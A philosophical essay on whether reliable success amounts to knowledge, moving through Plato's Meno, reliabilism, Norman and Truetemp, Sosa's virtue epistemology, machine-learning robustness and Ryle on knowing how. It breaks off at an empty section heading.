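# Knowledge and Reliable Capacity: Whether Versatility and Reason-Giving Mark Genuine Competence

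## Knowledge, ability and performance: the terms of the contrast

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, has long had to explain how knowing something differs from reliably getting it right. On many accounts, a person can answer correctly or perform a task well without knowing what they are doing. The same doubt now arises about laboratory animals and about computer systems that pass professional exams. The problem goes back to Plato's *Meno* (1924, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation), in which Socrates and Meno, a visitor to Athens, ask, among other things, what makes someone a good guide to action.

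### The road to Larissa

Socrates imagines two guides to Larissa, a town in Meno's native Thessaly. One knows the road, and the other has never been there and has only a right opinion about which road it is. Both get their travellers to Larissa. Meno objects that the guide who knows will always find the way, while the guide with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second guide will lead travellers just as well for as long as his opinion stays right. Meno then reasonably wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more highly than right opinion.

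Socrates answers with the statues of Daedalus, the legendary sculptor whose figures could move and would run off unless their owner tied them up. He says true opinions do nothing but good while they last, but they do not last until their holder ties them down with what Lamb translates as "causal reasoning" and the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Text Analysis Presentation* calls "an account of the reason why". They then become knowledge and stay put. Plato here joins two claims about knowledge, that the knower has worked out the reason for the opinion and that the opinion lasts. An opinion can have one of these features without the other. A traveler may keep to the right road out of obstinacy, or may work out the route correctly and forget it by the next morning.

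A little later Socrates suggests that Themistocles and other Athenian statesmen governed by good opinion alone, much as soothsayers say many true things without understanding them, and that this is why they could not make other men like themselves. On this view, nobody could have detected the statesmen's lack of knowledge by examining their successes, and it became apparent only when they had to pass on what they had to others.

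### Whether knowledge lasts longer

The best-known modern version of Plato's answer is the philosopher Timothy Williamson's claim that knowledge withstands contrary evidence better than a belief that merely happens to be true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of knowledge* applies this claim to the traveller: if he has only a true belief about the road, he may turn back when it bends unexpectedly, but if he knows the way, misleading signs are less likely to deter him.

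Williamson's own example, from his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), concerns a burglar, and Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, quotes the passage in full. The burglar ransacks a house all night, although every extra hour adds to the risk of discovery. Why did he stay? Williamson's explanation is that he knew, when he went in, that there was a diamond in the house. Suppose instead that he had only believed it truly. He might have relied on a tip that the diamond was under the bed, when in fact it lay in a drawer. He looks under the bed, finds nothing, gives up a belief that was true all along, and goes home. Williamson states the point as a comparison of probabilities. Let A stand for his searching all night, K for his entering with knowledge of the diamond, and T for his entering with a true belief that falls short of knowledge. Given suitable background conditions,

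Pr(A | K) > Pr(A | T)

where the upright bar means "given that". Someone who cites the burglar's knowledge makes his persistence more probable than someone who cites only his true belief, and to that extent explains it better.

The contrast between knowledge and mere belief depends on the passage of time. It makes no difference at the instant when the burglar pulls open a drawer. But Williamson (2015) points out in *Knowledge and belief* that we usually want to explain actions that take a while, and that evidence comes in along the way. A reporter who knows that a politician is at home will keep knocking longer than one who only believes it, so she is more likely to get her interview.

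Williamson doubts that any improved form of true belief could replace knowledge in explaining action. For any substitute that is not equivalent to knowledge, he expects to find a case where the difference changes what the person does, though he admits that his method for finding such cases is not a proof. If the substitute is true belief that doesn't rest on false premises, he can describe a burglar who has no false premises but meets misleading evidence halfway through his search and leaves. If the substitute also requires the burglar to keep his belief whatever he finds, it no longer matches knowledge, since people know many things without being stubborn about them. McGlynn (2008), in *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, objects that Williamson's expectation is exactly what needs proof, and offers a possible counterexample. Williamson requires that knowledge be safe,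 meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. In a case devised by Neta and Rohrbaugh, someone drinks a glass of pure water beside a lottery winner who would have poisoned it had she lost. The drinker's belief that the water is pure could easily have been false, yet nothing in the room differs from an ordinary room with an ordinary glass of water. If the burglar's belief were unsafe only in this way, it is hard to see why he would go home any earlier.

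Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, raise a different objection, using Williamson's companion example of a caller who may take offence when nobody answers the door. They grant that, on plausible assumptions, the caller is more likely to keep his belief if he knew than if he merely believed, since a mere believer may find a hole in his grounds when he thinks them over after the unanswered knock. But they think nobody can settle whether the difference is big enough to matter without inventing implausibly precise probabilities. They propose instead that the caller had a true belief that would survive scrutiny, which predicts his annoyance as well as knowledge does. This may seem to describe a present state by what happens to it later, but they reply that whatever makes the belief durable is already there when he knocks. Logins defends Williamson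 against such challenges and also argues, without relying on actions, that we need knowledge to explain certain attitudes, such as taking offence.

These philosophers' probabilities are judgements about imagined burglars and callers, and the cases support a weaker claim than Williamson's. A belief with good grounds tends to outlast one without, as Plato thought. But durability alone cannot be the mark of knowledge, because a dogmatist's beliefs also last and people forget things they once knew. Magnus and Cohen seem right that whatever keeps the burglar's belief in place explains his long search. Whether that amounts to knowledge is a separate question, and distinguishing the two requires more exact terms than "knows" and "believes".

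### Performance, capacity and competence

Take two home bakers, Anna and Ben.

A performance is what a person or system does on a particular occasion, judged as a success or failure. Baking this morning's loaf was a performance, whether the loaf came out well or burnt. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have it even when those conditions are absent. Dough in the refrigerator has a disposition to rise in a warm room, and Anna has a disposition to bake good bread even while she is asleep.

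A reliable capacity is a disposition to succeed at a kind of task in a high share of cases within stated circumstances. For example, nineteen of every twenty loaves Anna bakes in her own kitchen, with her own oven and her usual flour, are good. The claim about her reliability must include those circumstances, because the share would drop if loaves baked on campfires were also counted, even though Anna had not changed. Ben's record in his own kitchen is also nineteen in twenty.

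Ben and Anna both bake good bread reliably, but they do it differently. Ben turns the oven dial to a scratch he once made on it and takes the loaf out when a certain radio programme ends. If the dial is replaced or the station changes its schedule, he burns the bread. He has a narrow skill, which means that he succeeds reliably but fails when the task or circumstances change in ways that should not matter. Anna watches the crust, taps the bottom of the loaf and leaves it in longer if it sounds dull. She still gets good bread in a friend's kitchen with a weak oven, and she can make rolls, which she had not tried before. This is transfer, which means success on tasks or in circumstances that differ from those in which she acquired the capacity. Her competence is whatever in her explains her success and would let her succeed in changed circumstances and at related tasks.

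This definition leaves open what the competence consists of, which might be a stock of facts, a trained eye, or some of each. What "should not matter" is also a judgement that depends on how one describes the task. A new dial should make no difference if the task is baking bread, but if the task is baking bread in this oven with this dial, Ben is doing all that anyone asked of him. Two people who disagree about whether a skill is narrow may have different tasks in mind, so it helps to agree on the task before looking at any results.

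"Knowing that" is knowledge of a fact, such as Anna's knowledge that very hot water kills yeast. "Knowing how" is knowledge of how to do something, such as her knowledge of how to bake bread. Ben may have learned the same fact about yeast from the packet and still be unable to bake bread. Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that "knowing how" is not a kind of "knowing that", and philosophers have disagreed about this since.

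### How a learned system is made and tested

Most of the artificial systems people now ask these questions about are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to data instead of from written rules. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner describe the usual kind, the neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training starts with weights that produce poor outputs. The developers run an example through the network, and a loss function measures how far the output falls short of the one they want. An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Over the millions or billions of examples in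 the training data, these shifts add up to a network that does the task well. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the basic task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, so that after "To be or not to" the network gives a high probability to "be". Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked.

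A network could reach a low loss on its training data through something close to memorisation, so developers also keep test data, which are examples left out of training. If the developers set aside a random part of a large collection, the test cases will resemble the training cases. A good score is then evidence that the network is reliable in circumstances like those of training, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of case. Millière and Buckner use the statistical term interpolation for prediction in regions that the training examples cover well, and extrapolation, or out-of-distribution generalisation, for prediction where the examples are few or missing. To test extrapolation, researchers have to control what goes into training. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the verb stood right next to its subject, and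 the models still matched verb to subject correctly in new sentences where many words came between. It is not always so clear whether a test case is like the training cases, because that depends on which similarities one counts. If a model was trained on a large part of the internet, it can be hard even to establish that a test question was absent from the training text.

Anna and Ben's problem therefore also arises for machines. A network may succeed by relying on a superficial pattern that happens to accompany the right answers in both the training and the test data, as Ben relies on his radio programme. Millière and Buckner conclude that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that further findings can overturn. They apply the same caution to failures, since an incidental demand, unrelated to the ability being tested, may cause a system to fail. They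 also warn against inferring what a network can do from its training task alone. A network trained to predict the next token may be able to do more than that, and one has to study the trained network itself to find out.

### Three proposed marks and three questions

Philosophers have proposed several features that would set knowledge apart from mere reliable success. Three of them bear directly on Anna and Ben and on learned systems:

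- Versatility: one piece of knowledge is available for many different tasks, inferences and goals.
- Performance-transcendence: knowledge can be present when performance is absent, and no finite record of performance fixes what someone knows.
- Rational justification: a person who knows stands in a relation to good reasons for what they believe or do, whether or not they can state those reasons.

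"Performance-transcendence" has no settled use in philosophy and is only a working label here for the pair of claims beside it. When a person or a system gives a reason for an answer, the explanation is "faithful" if the reason corresponds to what actually produced the answer, so a reason can justify an answer well without being faithful.

People can easily confuse whether a system knows something, whether it is competent, and whether someone can rely on it in a particular use. Some theories closely connect these questions. Reliabilists, for instance, define knowledge as true belief produced by a reliable process. Edward Craig hypothesised that people came to have the concept of knowledge because they needed to pick out reliable informants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Value of Knowledge*. But the answers to the three questions can differ. Williamson describes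 a pilot who knows that he is flying above the Atlantic, and then the same pilot in a perfect flight simulator, where he has the same belief but it is false, so he does not know it. Nothing inside his head has changed and he is just as skilled at the controls, so he has lost knowledge without becoming less competent.

Whether a person or system can be relied on depends on the use. A traveller who wants to reach Larissa on a clear day, by an intact road, can safely hire the guide with the right opinion. Ben's family can count on his bread as long as the radio station keeps to its schedule. Anna is competent, but she is unlikely to succeed on the evening when her oven keeps cutting out. Someone deciding whether to use a system for a fixed task under steady conditions may need only a well-measured reliable capacity. Competence becomes important when conditions will change in ways that nobody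 can list beforehand, because no record gathered under the old conditions covers the new ones.

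## What reliability secures and what it leaves out

Reliability may be all that a fixed task under steady conditions requires. Reliabilists go further and hold that reliability is what justifies a belief and that, together with truth and perhaps one further condition, it makes the belief knowledge. On their view, a guide could know the road to Larissa without being able to explain, even to himself, why it is the right road.

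### The case for reliabilism

Mercury expands with heat by a law of nature, so when a sound thermometer reads 20 degrees, the room is at 20 degrees. David Armstrong proposed in 1973 that some beliefs are connected to the facts in the same way. He meant beliefs that people do not infer from other beliefs, such as the belief that the room is warm. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes Armstrong's condition that there must be a law-like connection between a person's believing that p and the state of affairs that makes p true, such that, given the belief, p must be so. The believer does not need to be aware that any such law exists.

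If every justified belief needs a reason, and that reason needs a reason of its own, the chain never ends. On Armstrong's reliabilist model, the chain can end in perception, because a perceptual belief owes its standing to a law of nature and needs no further belief to support it.

Few human beliefs come with a guarantee as strict as Armstrong's. Alvin Goldman asked for less in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), the starting point for most later reliabilists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Goldman first argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Suppose Arthur has good grounds for two beliefs that together entail a third, but he holds the third only because he would like it to be true. His belief is unjustified because he didn't base it on those grounds. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation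 often lead to false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman concluded that good ways of forming beliefs differ from bad ones in the share of true beliefs they produce. He left the required share vague, but it has to be well above half and can be below 100%.

The theory has two main rules. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that does not start from beliefs, such as seeing. An inferred belief is justified if the beliefs it was inferred from are justified and the inference is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads to truths when it starts from truths. Goldman stated these rules in terms of causes, beliefs and truth, and deliberately left out words like "reasonable" because a definition of justification that relied on such words would be circular.

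A true belief from a reliable process can still fall short of knowledge. In an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell, a man looks at a stopped clock that reads 8:14, and by chance it is 8:14. Reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, and he is right, but he does not know what time it is. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge therefore requires two kinds of reliability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global and local. The process must do well both across its uses in general and in situations closely linked to the one at hand.

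Robert Brandom thinks that reliabilists overreach, but in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) he credits them with what he calls a founding insight. A true belief can be knowledge even if its holder cannot justify it, provided that it came from a capacity that reliably yields true beliefs in the circumstances. The stock example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females. In the philosophers' version, a trained sorter is nearly always right but cannot say how he does it. He may even believe that he goes by the look of the chicks when he is really responding to their smell. When he calls a chick male, it seems natural to say that he knows it is male. Anyone who denies this because the sorter can't explain himself will have trouble crediting small children with knowing that the dog is in the garden.

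An ordinary sorter doesn't fully support the insight, because he has seen his results and can offer a reason, namely that he is nearly always right. Brandom therefore considers a sorter who has no view about his own reliability and simply finds himself inclined to say "male". Brandom, who follows Wilfrid Sellars in tying knowledge to the giving of reasons, thinks such people could only be exceptions. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether even the exceptions know anything, debating the imaginary cases of Norman and Mr Truetemp.

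### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour approached his best-known case through several easier ones, which Hauptli's notes set out. Samantha believes, for no reason, that she is clairvoyant, and comes to believe that the President is in New York although she has good evidence that he is elsewhere. Casper has tested his supposed power many times and never confirmed it. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has any such power. In each case the power is real and the belief about the President is true, but the believer is ignoring evidence. Reliabilists can deal with all three cases by adding a condition. Goldman's own version required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief if they had used it. All three believers had such a process, since they could have weighed the evidence they ignored.

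Norman has no such evidence to weigh. BonJour's argument about him runs as follows:

1. According to reliabilists, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer had no reliable process available that would have overturned it.
2. Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable, it has produced in him the belief that the President is in New York, and nothing available to him would overturn that belief.
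3. Reliabilists must therefore count the belief as justified.
4. Norman has no evidence for or against his having such a power, and no other evidence about where the President is. From his own standpoint, he has no reason to hold the belief.
5. A belief that is unreasonable from its holder's own standpoint is not justified, however reliable its source.
6. Norman's belief is therefore not justified, and the reliabilist account is wrong.

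The dispute is mostly about step 5. BonJour defends it partly by arguing that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that anyone who did so would not believe things to which, as far as they knew, they had no reliable access. Hauptli responds with Robert Fogelin's observation about how people sense the position of their own limbs. Most people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, but they have no idea how they can tell and have never reflected on the matter. Nobody thinks them irresponsible, even if they accept the folk theory of five senses, which rules the ability out.

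Fogelin's example does seem to defeat any general duty to examine the sources of one's beliefs, but it less clearly helps Norman. Since infancy, a person's sense of where their legs are has agreed with what they see and touch, whether or not they noticed, whereas Norman's belief about the President has no such history.

BonJour also has an argument that does not mention duty. Suppose Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to bet on either that belief or his clairvoyant belief about where the President is. It would be rational for him to bet on the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance never fails. An onlooker who knew about Norman's power could read the President's whereabouts off him as one reads the temperature off a thermometer, but Norman cannot do this because he does not know about his power. BonJour thus turns Armstrong's own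 comparison against him, since the person who learns something from a thermometer is the person reading it. A reliabilist can still reply that Norman knows where the President is without knowing that he knows, and that a sensible bet requires both.

Other reliabilists try to explain why readers feel that Norman's belief is unjustified. Goldman later suggested that people carry mental lists of reliable and unreliable ways of forming beliefs, and judge new cases by their resemblance to what is on the lists. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people distrust, so they reject Norman's belief even when told that his power is perfect. This explains the verdict well, but it turns a theory of what justification is into a theory of when people attribute it. Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to the theory itself, that a belief held without inference is justified only if it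 comes from a system, like eyesight, that developed through both learning and inborn constraints. Readers picture Norman's power as a sudden gift, perhaps from radioactive waste, which would fail this condition. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that the existing replies all fail. It proposes that the belief loses its justification in a different way, and explains the loss by mental mechanisms that monitor where beliefs come from. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, argues that BonJour's case assumes too easily that a person's own point of view can be separated from the psychological processes that produce his beliefs.

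*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes in full Keith Lehrer's case of Mr Truetemp, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon implants a small device in Truetemp's head, with a sensor the size of a pinhead on his scalp. The device measures the temperature accurately and causes him to think of the reading. It also makes him accept each thought as it comes. He doesn't know the device is there, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and never checks a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. The case puts Armstrong's thermometer inside a believer's head, and it removes the suspicion of magic because engineers could explain every step of the process.

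Lehrer reasons that Truetemp meets the reliabilist's conditions for knowledge, because his thought about the temperature is true and a reliable process produced it. But Truetemp has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are correct. He has correct information without knowing that it is correct, so Lehrer concludes that he does not know the temperature. This inference works only if knowing something requires some grasp that one's information is correct. Reliabilists deny this, so the case will persuade only readers who already find it obvious that Truetemp doesn't know.

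There is reason to distrust that reaction. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, gave people the Truetemp story either first or after other thought experiments. People who had just read a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knew than people who read his story first. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, thinks the story leaves out too much. Drawing on studies of real people who had acquired a new perceptual faculty, he argues that Truetemp's brain would have had to reorganise itself as theirs did. Once readers add this detail, the case counts for less against reliabilism. I think the conclusion that both stories still support is fairly modest.

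A person can have a reliable source of truths and still be in no position to rely on it. Anyone who says such a person has knowledge has to accept that people can know things through sources they can't sensibly rely on.

### Which cases count

BonJour and Lehrer stipulate that their characters' powers are reliable. For real capacities, someone has to work out the success rate, and Brandom uses another of Goldman's examples to argue that the facts alone do not determine it. A driver passes through a district full of papier-mâché barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and thinks, "That's a barn." His eyesight is good and he is right, but he would have thought the same looking at a façade, and many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn.

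Brandom asks whether the driver is a reliable judge of barns. Suppose façades outnumber real barns in the county, nearly all the barns in the state are real, and façades outnumber real barns in the country as a whole. The driver is then unreliable relative to the county and the country but reliable relative to the state, and he is in all three at once. Brandom concludes that even a complete physical description of the situation would not settle whether the driver is reliable. Someone has to choose the region, and that choice determines which cases matter.

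Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, contends that this argument does not undermine an account of knowledge as tracking the truth if the account defines tracking by conditional probabilities (how probable one thing is given another). Whether this reply works depends largely on what determines those probabilities. If they are simply frequencies among barns, we again have to decide which barns to count.

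Brandom's puzzle is a version of the generality problem, which also arises for the process inside the believer's head. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of his window one sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. His process counts as perception, as vision, and as seeing a maple in good light, and each of these has its own success rate. Goldman's rule gives no definite answer until someone specifies which rate applies.

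Some reliabilists look to psychology to decide how to describe the process. Lyons would describe it by the procedures the brain actually runs, together with conditions, such as lighting, that affect how they run. This description leaves out Smith's green socks, since they don't affect Smith's vision. Others look to ordinary speech. The philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. The viewers largely chose the same verbs, and their estimates of how reliable a process was correlated with their judgements of whether the belief was justified. Goldman has replied more recently that the problem arises everywhere and does little harm. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her way of shooting is fairly reliable without being able to specify it.

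These replies handle Smith's case better than the driver's. The driver's brain runs the same procedures in the same light whether he is in a county of barns or a county of façades, so we can't tell which county he is in from a description of what goes on in his head. Similarly, Goldman's onlooker has watched Geraldine in one gym and would need to see more before predicting how she shoots outdoors in a wind.

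The difficulty is easy to see in figures. The ones that follow are invented. A computer program reads handwritten addresses. It gets 99% of typical addresses right and 20% of atypical ones, such as those in cramped or slanting writing. If a is the share of atypical addresses in the mail, the program's overall success rate is

0.99 × (1 − a) + 0.20 × a

| Mail the program handles | Share of atypical addresses | Success rate |
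|---|---|---|
| Business letters | 5% | about 95% |
| Holiday postcards | 40% | about 67% |
| Envelopes chosen by an opponent who sends only atypical ones | 100% | 20% |

The program is the same in every row, but a manager can't get a single figure for its reliability unless she specifies the mix of mail. If she requires 90% reliability, the program passes as long as atypical addresses make up no more than about 11% of the mail.

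The program's other reliability figures follow from two, 99% for typical addresses and 20% for atypical ones. This pair is more informative than an average, but it isn't the program's real reliability, because it depends on how someone sorted the addresses into those two classes. If cramped writing is much harder for the program than slanting writing, the 20% will change whenever the mixture of the two changes. Dividing the cases more finely doesn't lead to a true figure either. Eventually each class holds a single envelope, which the program either reads correctly or does not, and "reliable" then means only "right this time". Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson have raised the same worry about one attempt to solve the generality problem by ever finer division.

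Reliability can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of believing weather forecasts, which is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. Success rates are still useful, but anyone who relies on one needs some reason to expect the circumstances that produced it to continue.

### Success that comes from competence

Ernest Sosa starts with individual successes instead of the average. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he asks what makes an archer's shot good. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows the archer's skill. It can be both and still owe its success to luck. Suppose a skilled archer releases a shot that would normally hit, but a gust blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it is accurate because it is adroit, so that the hit manifests the archer's competence.

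Beliefs work the same way on his account. A belief is accurate if it is true, and apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. The man with the stopped clock has a true belief, but only by coincidence. *How to be a capacitist* (Kelp 2023) describes a case with the same structure as the two gusts. Someone sees a lifelike robot dog and thinks that there is a dog in front of him, and a real dog happens to be hidden behind it. He is using his ability to recognise dogs, but he has applied it to a robot, and his belief is true because of the hidden dog.

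Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. A chicken-sexer who has no opinion about his own reliability can have animal knowledge that a chick is male. He gains reflective knowledge when he also comes to believe, through a competence for judging his own reliability, that his sorting can be trusted. The distinction allows Sosa to accept both reliabilism's founding insight and much of BonJour's worry, since a person with no view of his own reliability has animal knowledge but lacks reflective knowledge. It also leads Sosa to the unusual verdict that the driver looking at the real barn has animal knowledge, because his good eyesight explains why he is right, even though he could easily have been wrong.

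The second level, knowing that a source is reliable, requires a check that could have shown the source to be wrong. Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads and has no independent grounds for trusting it. Each time the gauge reads "full," she believes on that basis that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After many such occasions, she concludes that it is reliable. The gauge may be excellent, but her method could never have revealed a mistake, as checking the tank with a dipstick could.

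The Truetemp case tests what counts as a competence. *On Mr Truetemp’s Lack of Virtue* argues that Truetemp lacks one because a competence in Sosa's sense is a skill, like archery, that comes from instruction and long practice, and he has had neither. This requirement is too strict, since nobody takes lessons in seeing colours, and the same paper counts perception among the natural capacities that give people knowledge. A better reason to doubt Truetemp's competence is that the device might not be part of his own abilities, in which case the surgeon deserves the credit for his true beliefs. But that reason would be weaker if he had lived with the device for years and adjusted to it, as Beebe supposes.

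Sosa's account also depends on which circumstances count as suitable. An archer's competence is a disposition to hit targets in conditions suitable for archery, so missing in a hurricane doesn't count against her. Ben, who sets his oven by a scratch on the dial and times his loaf by the end of a radio programme, succeeds through a disposition that works well in his own kitchen. Whether his loaf manifests competence depends on whether a working radio is among the conditions suitable for baking. Distinguishing him from Anna requires asking what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

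### The argument for robustness

That question matters in practice when people form beliefs by consulting a learned system. Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) begins with a system for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues. The developers took X-rays of healthy and infected patients from separate collections, and the system learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the space above the patients' shoulders. It did very well on test images from those collections. Vandenburgh asks whether a doctor who believes the system's verdict, and is right, knows that the patient has Covid. The argument concerns the doctor's knowledge, so it does not require the system to know anything.

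He argues that trusting a system means treating its output as enough to settle a belief and to act on, and that this is appropriate only for someone in a position to know that the output is true. Like Williamson, he holds that a belief must be safe to count as knowledge, meaning that it could not easily have been false. A high success rate does not ensure safety, so it is not enough for trust.

An old puzzle about evidence shows the difference between a success rate and safety. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in town. Blaming the company would be right four times in five, but a court should not find against it on that figure alone, because the figure has no connection with this crash. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that reports "healthy" for everybody is right 98% of the time.

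An output is safe if it is true in every situation within some small distance of the actual one in which the system gives the same output. An average success rate over many cases can hide a failure in a situation close to the actual one. To look for such failures in the Covid detector, DeGrave and colleagues made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from infected patients, and the system did worse on them. One can test a bird classifier similarly by showing it a warbler against the watery background where gulls usually appear.

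Vandenburgh allows a system to use some irrelevant information. He describes a simple program that receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report the value of x, so y is irrelevant. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0. Since y never changes the answer, the answers are safe. An inspector who found y in the calculation would have a reason to investigate further, but not yet a reason to reject the program.

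Defenders of reliabilism about computers can respond that all this is already part of reliability. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, for example, want evidence that a system works where people actually use it, and they treat robustness as one sign of that. In many cases the two views will recommend the same tests. They differ over a system that uses a shortcut which nearly always holds. If gulls almost always appear over water, a classifier that looks for water may have an excellent record in the field, and the reliabilist has little reason to object. On Vandenburgh's view its verdicts are still unsafe, because it would have given the same answer for a warbler against the same background.

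Vandenburgh's own examples show that safety, like reliability, depends on a judgement about which cases count. A mathematical measure of distance cannot replace that judgement. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel of the X-ray may change, though the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of an infected patient's, the two images are identical but the situations are very different. Vandenburgh proposes that an error counts as near when it is likely enough in the place where people use the system. If a detector mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid, its Covid diagnoses can still be safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the detector's correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS. These diagnoses are like the belief of the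 driver among the façades, and Vandenburgh, unlike Sosa, denies that the driver knows.

For the same reason, he asks for only limited robustness against deliberate attack. Researchers have changed an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, but people are easy to deceive too. A zoo visitor can usually know that she is looking at a zebra even though someone could have painted a mule. The possibility of deception matters only if someone is likely to attempt it. A hospital can therefore make its doctors' beliefs safer by securing its image files, without changing the system's competence.

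## Knowing how to do something and merely being able to do it

The doubt about whether reliable success amounts to knowledge also applies to actions. A skater may land a jump every time and perhaps still not know how to do it. Gilbert Ryle set the terms of the modern debate in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he claimed that knowing how to do something is more than being able to do it, and that the extra element is not simply knowledge of facts. Many later philosophers have accepted one of these claims and rejected the other.

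### Drill and training

A recruit learns to slope arms, or bring his rifle to his shoulder in the approved way, by repeating the same motions until he can do it in his sleep. Ryle called this drill. It produces habits, in which each performance copies the one before. To become a good marksman or map-reader, the recruit needs training. His instructor criticises his attempts and shows him better ones, and he learns to use his own judgement, so that each attempt changes how he makes the next. Training includes plenty of drill, but it produces what Ryle called an intelligent capacity.

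Ryle wrote that "to be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them" (quoted in Löwenstein, *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*). A good clock satisfies the criteria for keeping time but doesn't apply them. Ben's loaves meet the standard for good bread, but his dial and radio regulate the baking, whereas Anna applies the standard herself when she taps a loaf. This would also explain why her skill transfers, since someone who checks the bread against a standard can notice that an unfamiliar oven is running cold.

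The line between habit and skill is less sharp than Ryle suggests. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, argues that Ryle conflates two senses of acting automatically, one of which is the ability to succeed without paying attention. An experienced driver can change gear while talking to a passenger and still react at once to a grinding noise. Her inattention doesn't make her skill a mere habit. A better test of skill is whether she would correct herself if something went wrong, but an observer can't tell this from a drive where nothing does.

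### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting some truth about how to act and then putting it into practice. Consulting a truth is itself something people can do stupidly. A chess player may know many sound maxims and think of the wrong one for the position. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of consulting, nobody could begin to act intelligently.

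Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct this argument. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* starts from three assumptions: whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it, knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact, and people can use their knowledge of a fact only by contemplating it. Applied to Anna, it runs as follows:

1. Anna bakes a loaf, so she uses her knowledge of how to bake one.
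2. That knowledge consists in knowing some fact, p, so she uses her knowledge that p.
3. To use her knowledge that p, she has to contemplate p.
4. Contemplating p is also something she does, so she uses her knowledge of how to contemplate p.
5. That knowledge consists in knowing a further fact, q, which she also has to contemplate, and so on without end.

Anna bakes even though she cannot contemplate infinitely many facts, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Ryle rejected the assumption that knowing how reduces to knowing that.

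Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that step 3 is wrong. Someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door uses her knowledge that the door opens this way, but she need not put that knowledge into words, even silently. Williamson and the philosopher Jason Stanley, drawing on Ginet, also question the assumption that every action uses know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. If a driver simply becomes aware of a red light as she brakes, she needs no special know-how to do so, and step 4 fails too.

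These replies refute the legend, at least as an account of what goes on in people's heads. Löwenstein thinks the regress returns when applying a fact takes the place of contemplating it, because knowing a fact does not ensure that a person applies it at the right moment, and people do this more or less intelligently. Stanley answers that the relevant knowledge is applied automatically, and that an automatic process can work well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly. Löwenstein offers reading as a counterexample. People who pass a street sign often read it without meaning to, and they still exercise their know-how. He also follows Ellen Fridland in pointing out that a skilled person has to select, from everything she knows, what fits her situation. It would be odd not to count this selection as part of her skill.

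Stanley also replies that the argument would threaten Ryle's own view. If a person needs further know-how to use a fact, it is unclear why she would not need further know-how to use a skill. Löwenstein responds that a skill is an ability, and people exercise abilities without first having to apply them. But an intellectualist can say the same about knowledge of facts, as Ginet did with the door. The regress shows that people must at some point act on what they have without consulting anything further. It doesn't rule out that what they have is knowledge of a fact, and some scholars think Ryle never meant it to.

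### Knowing that this is a way to do it

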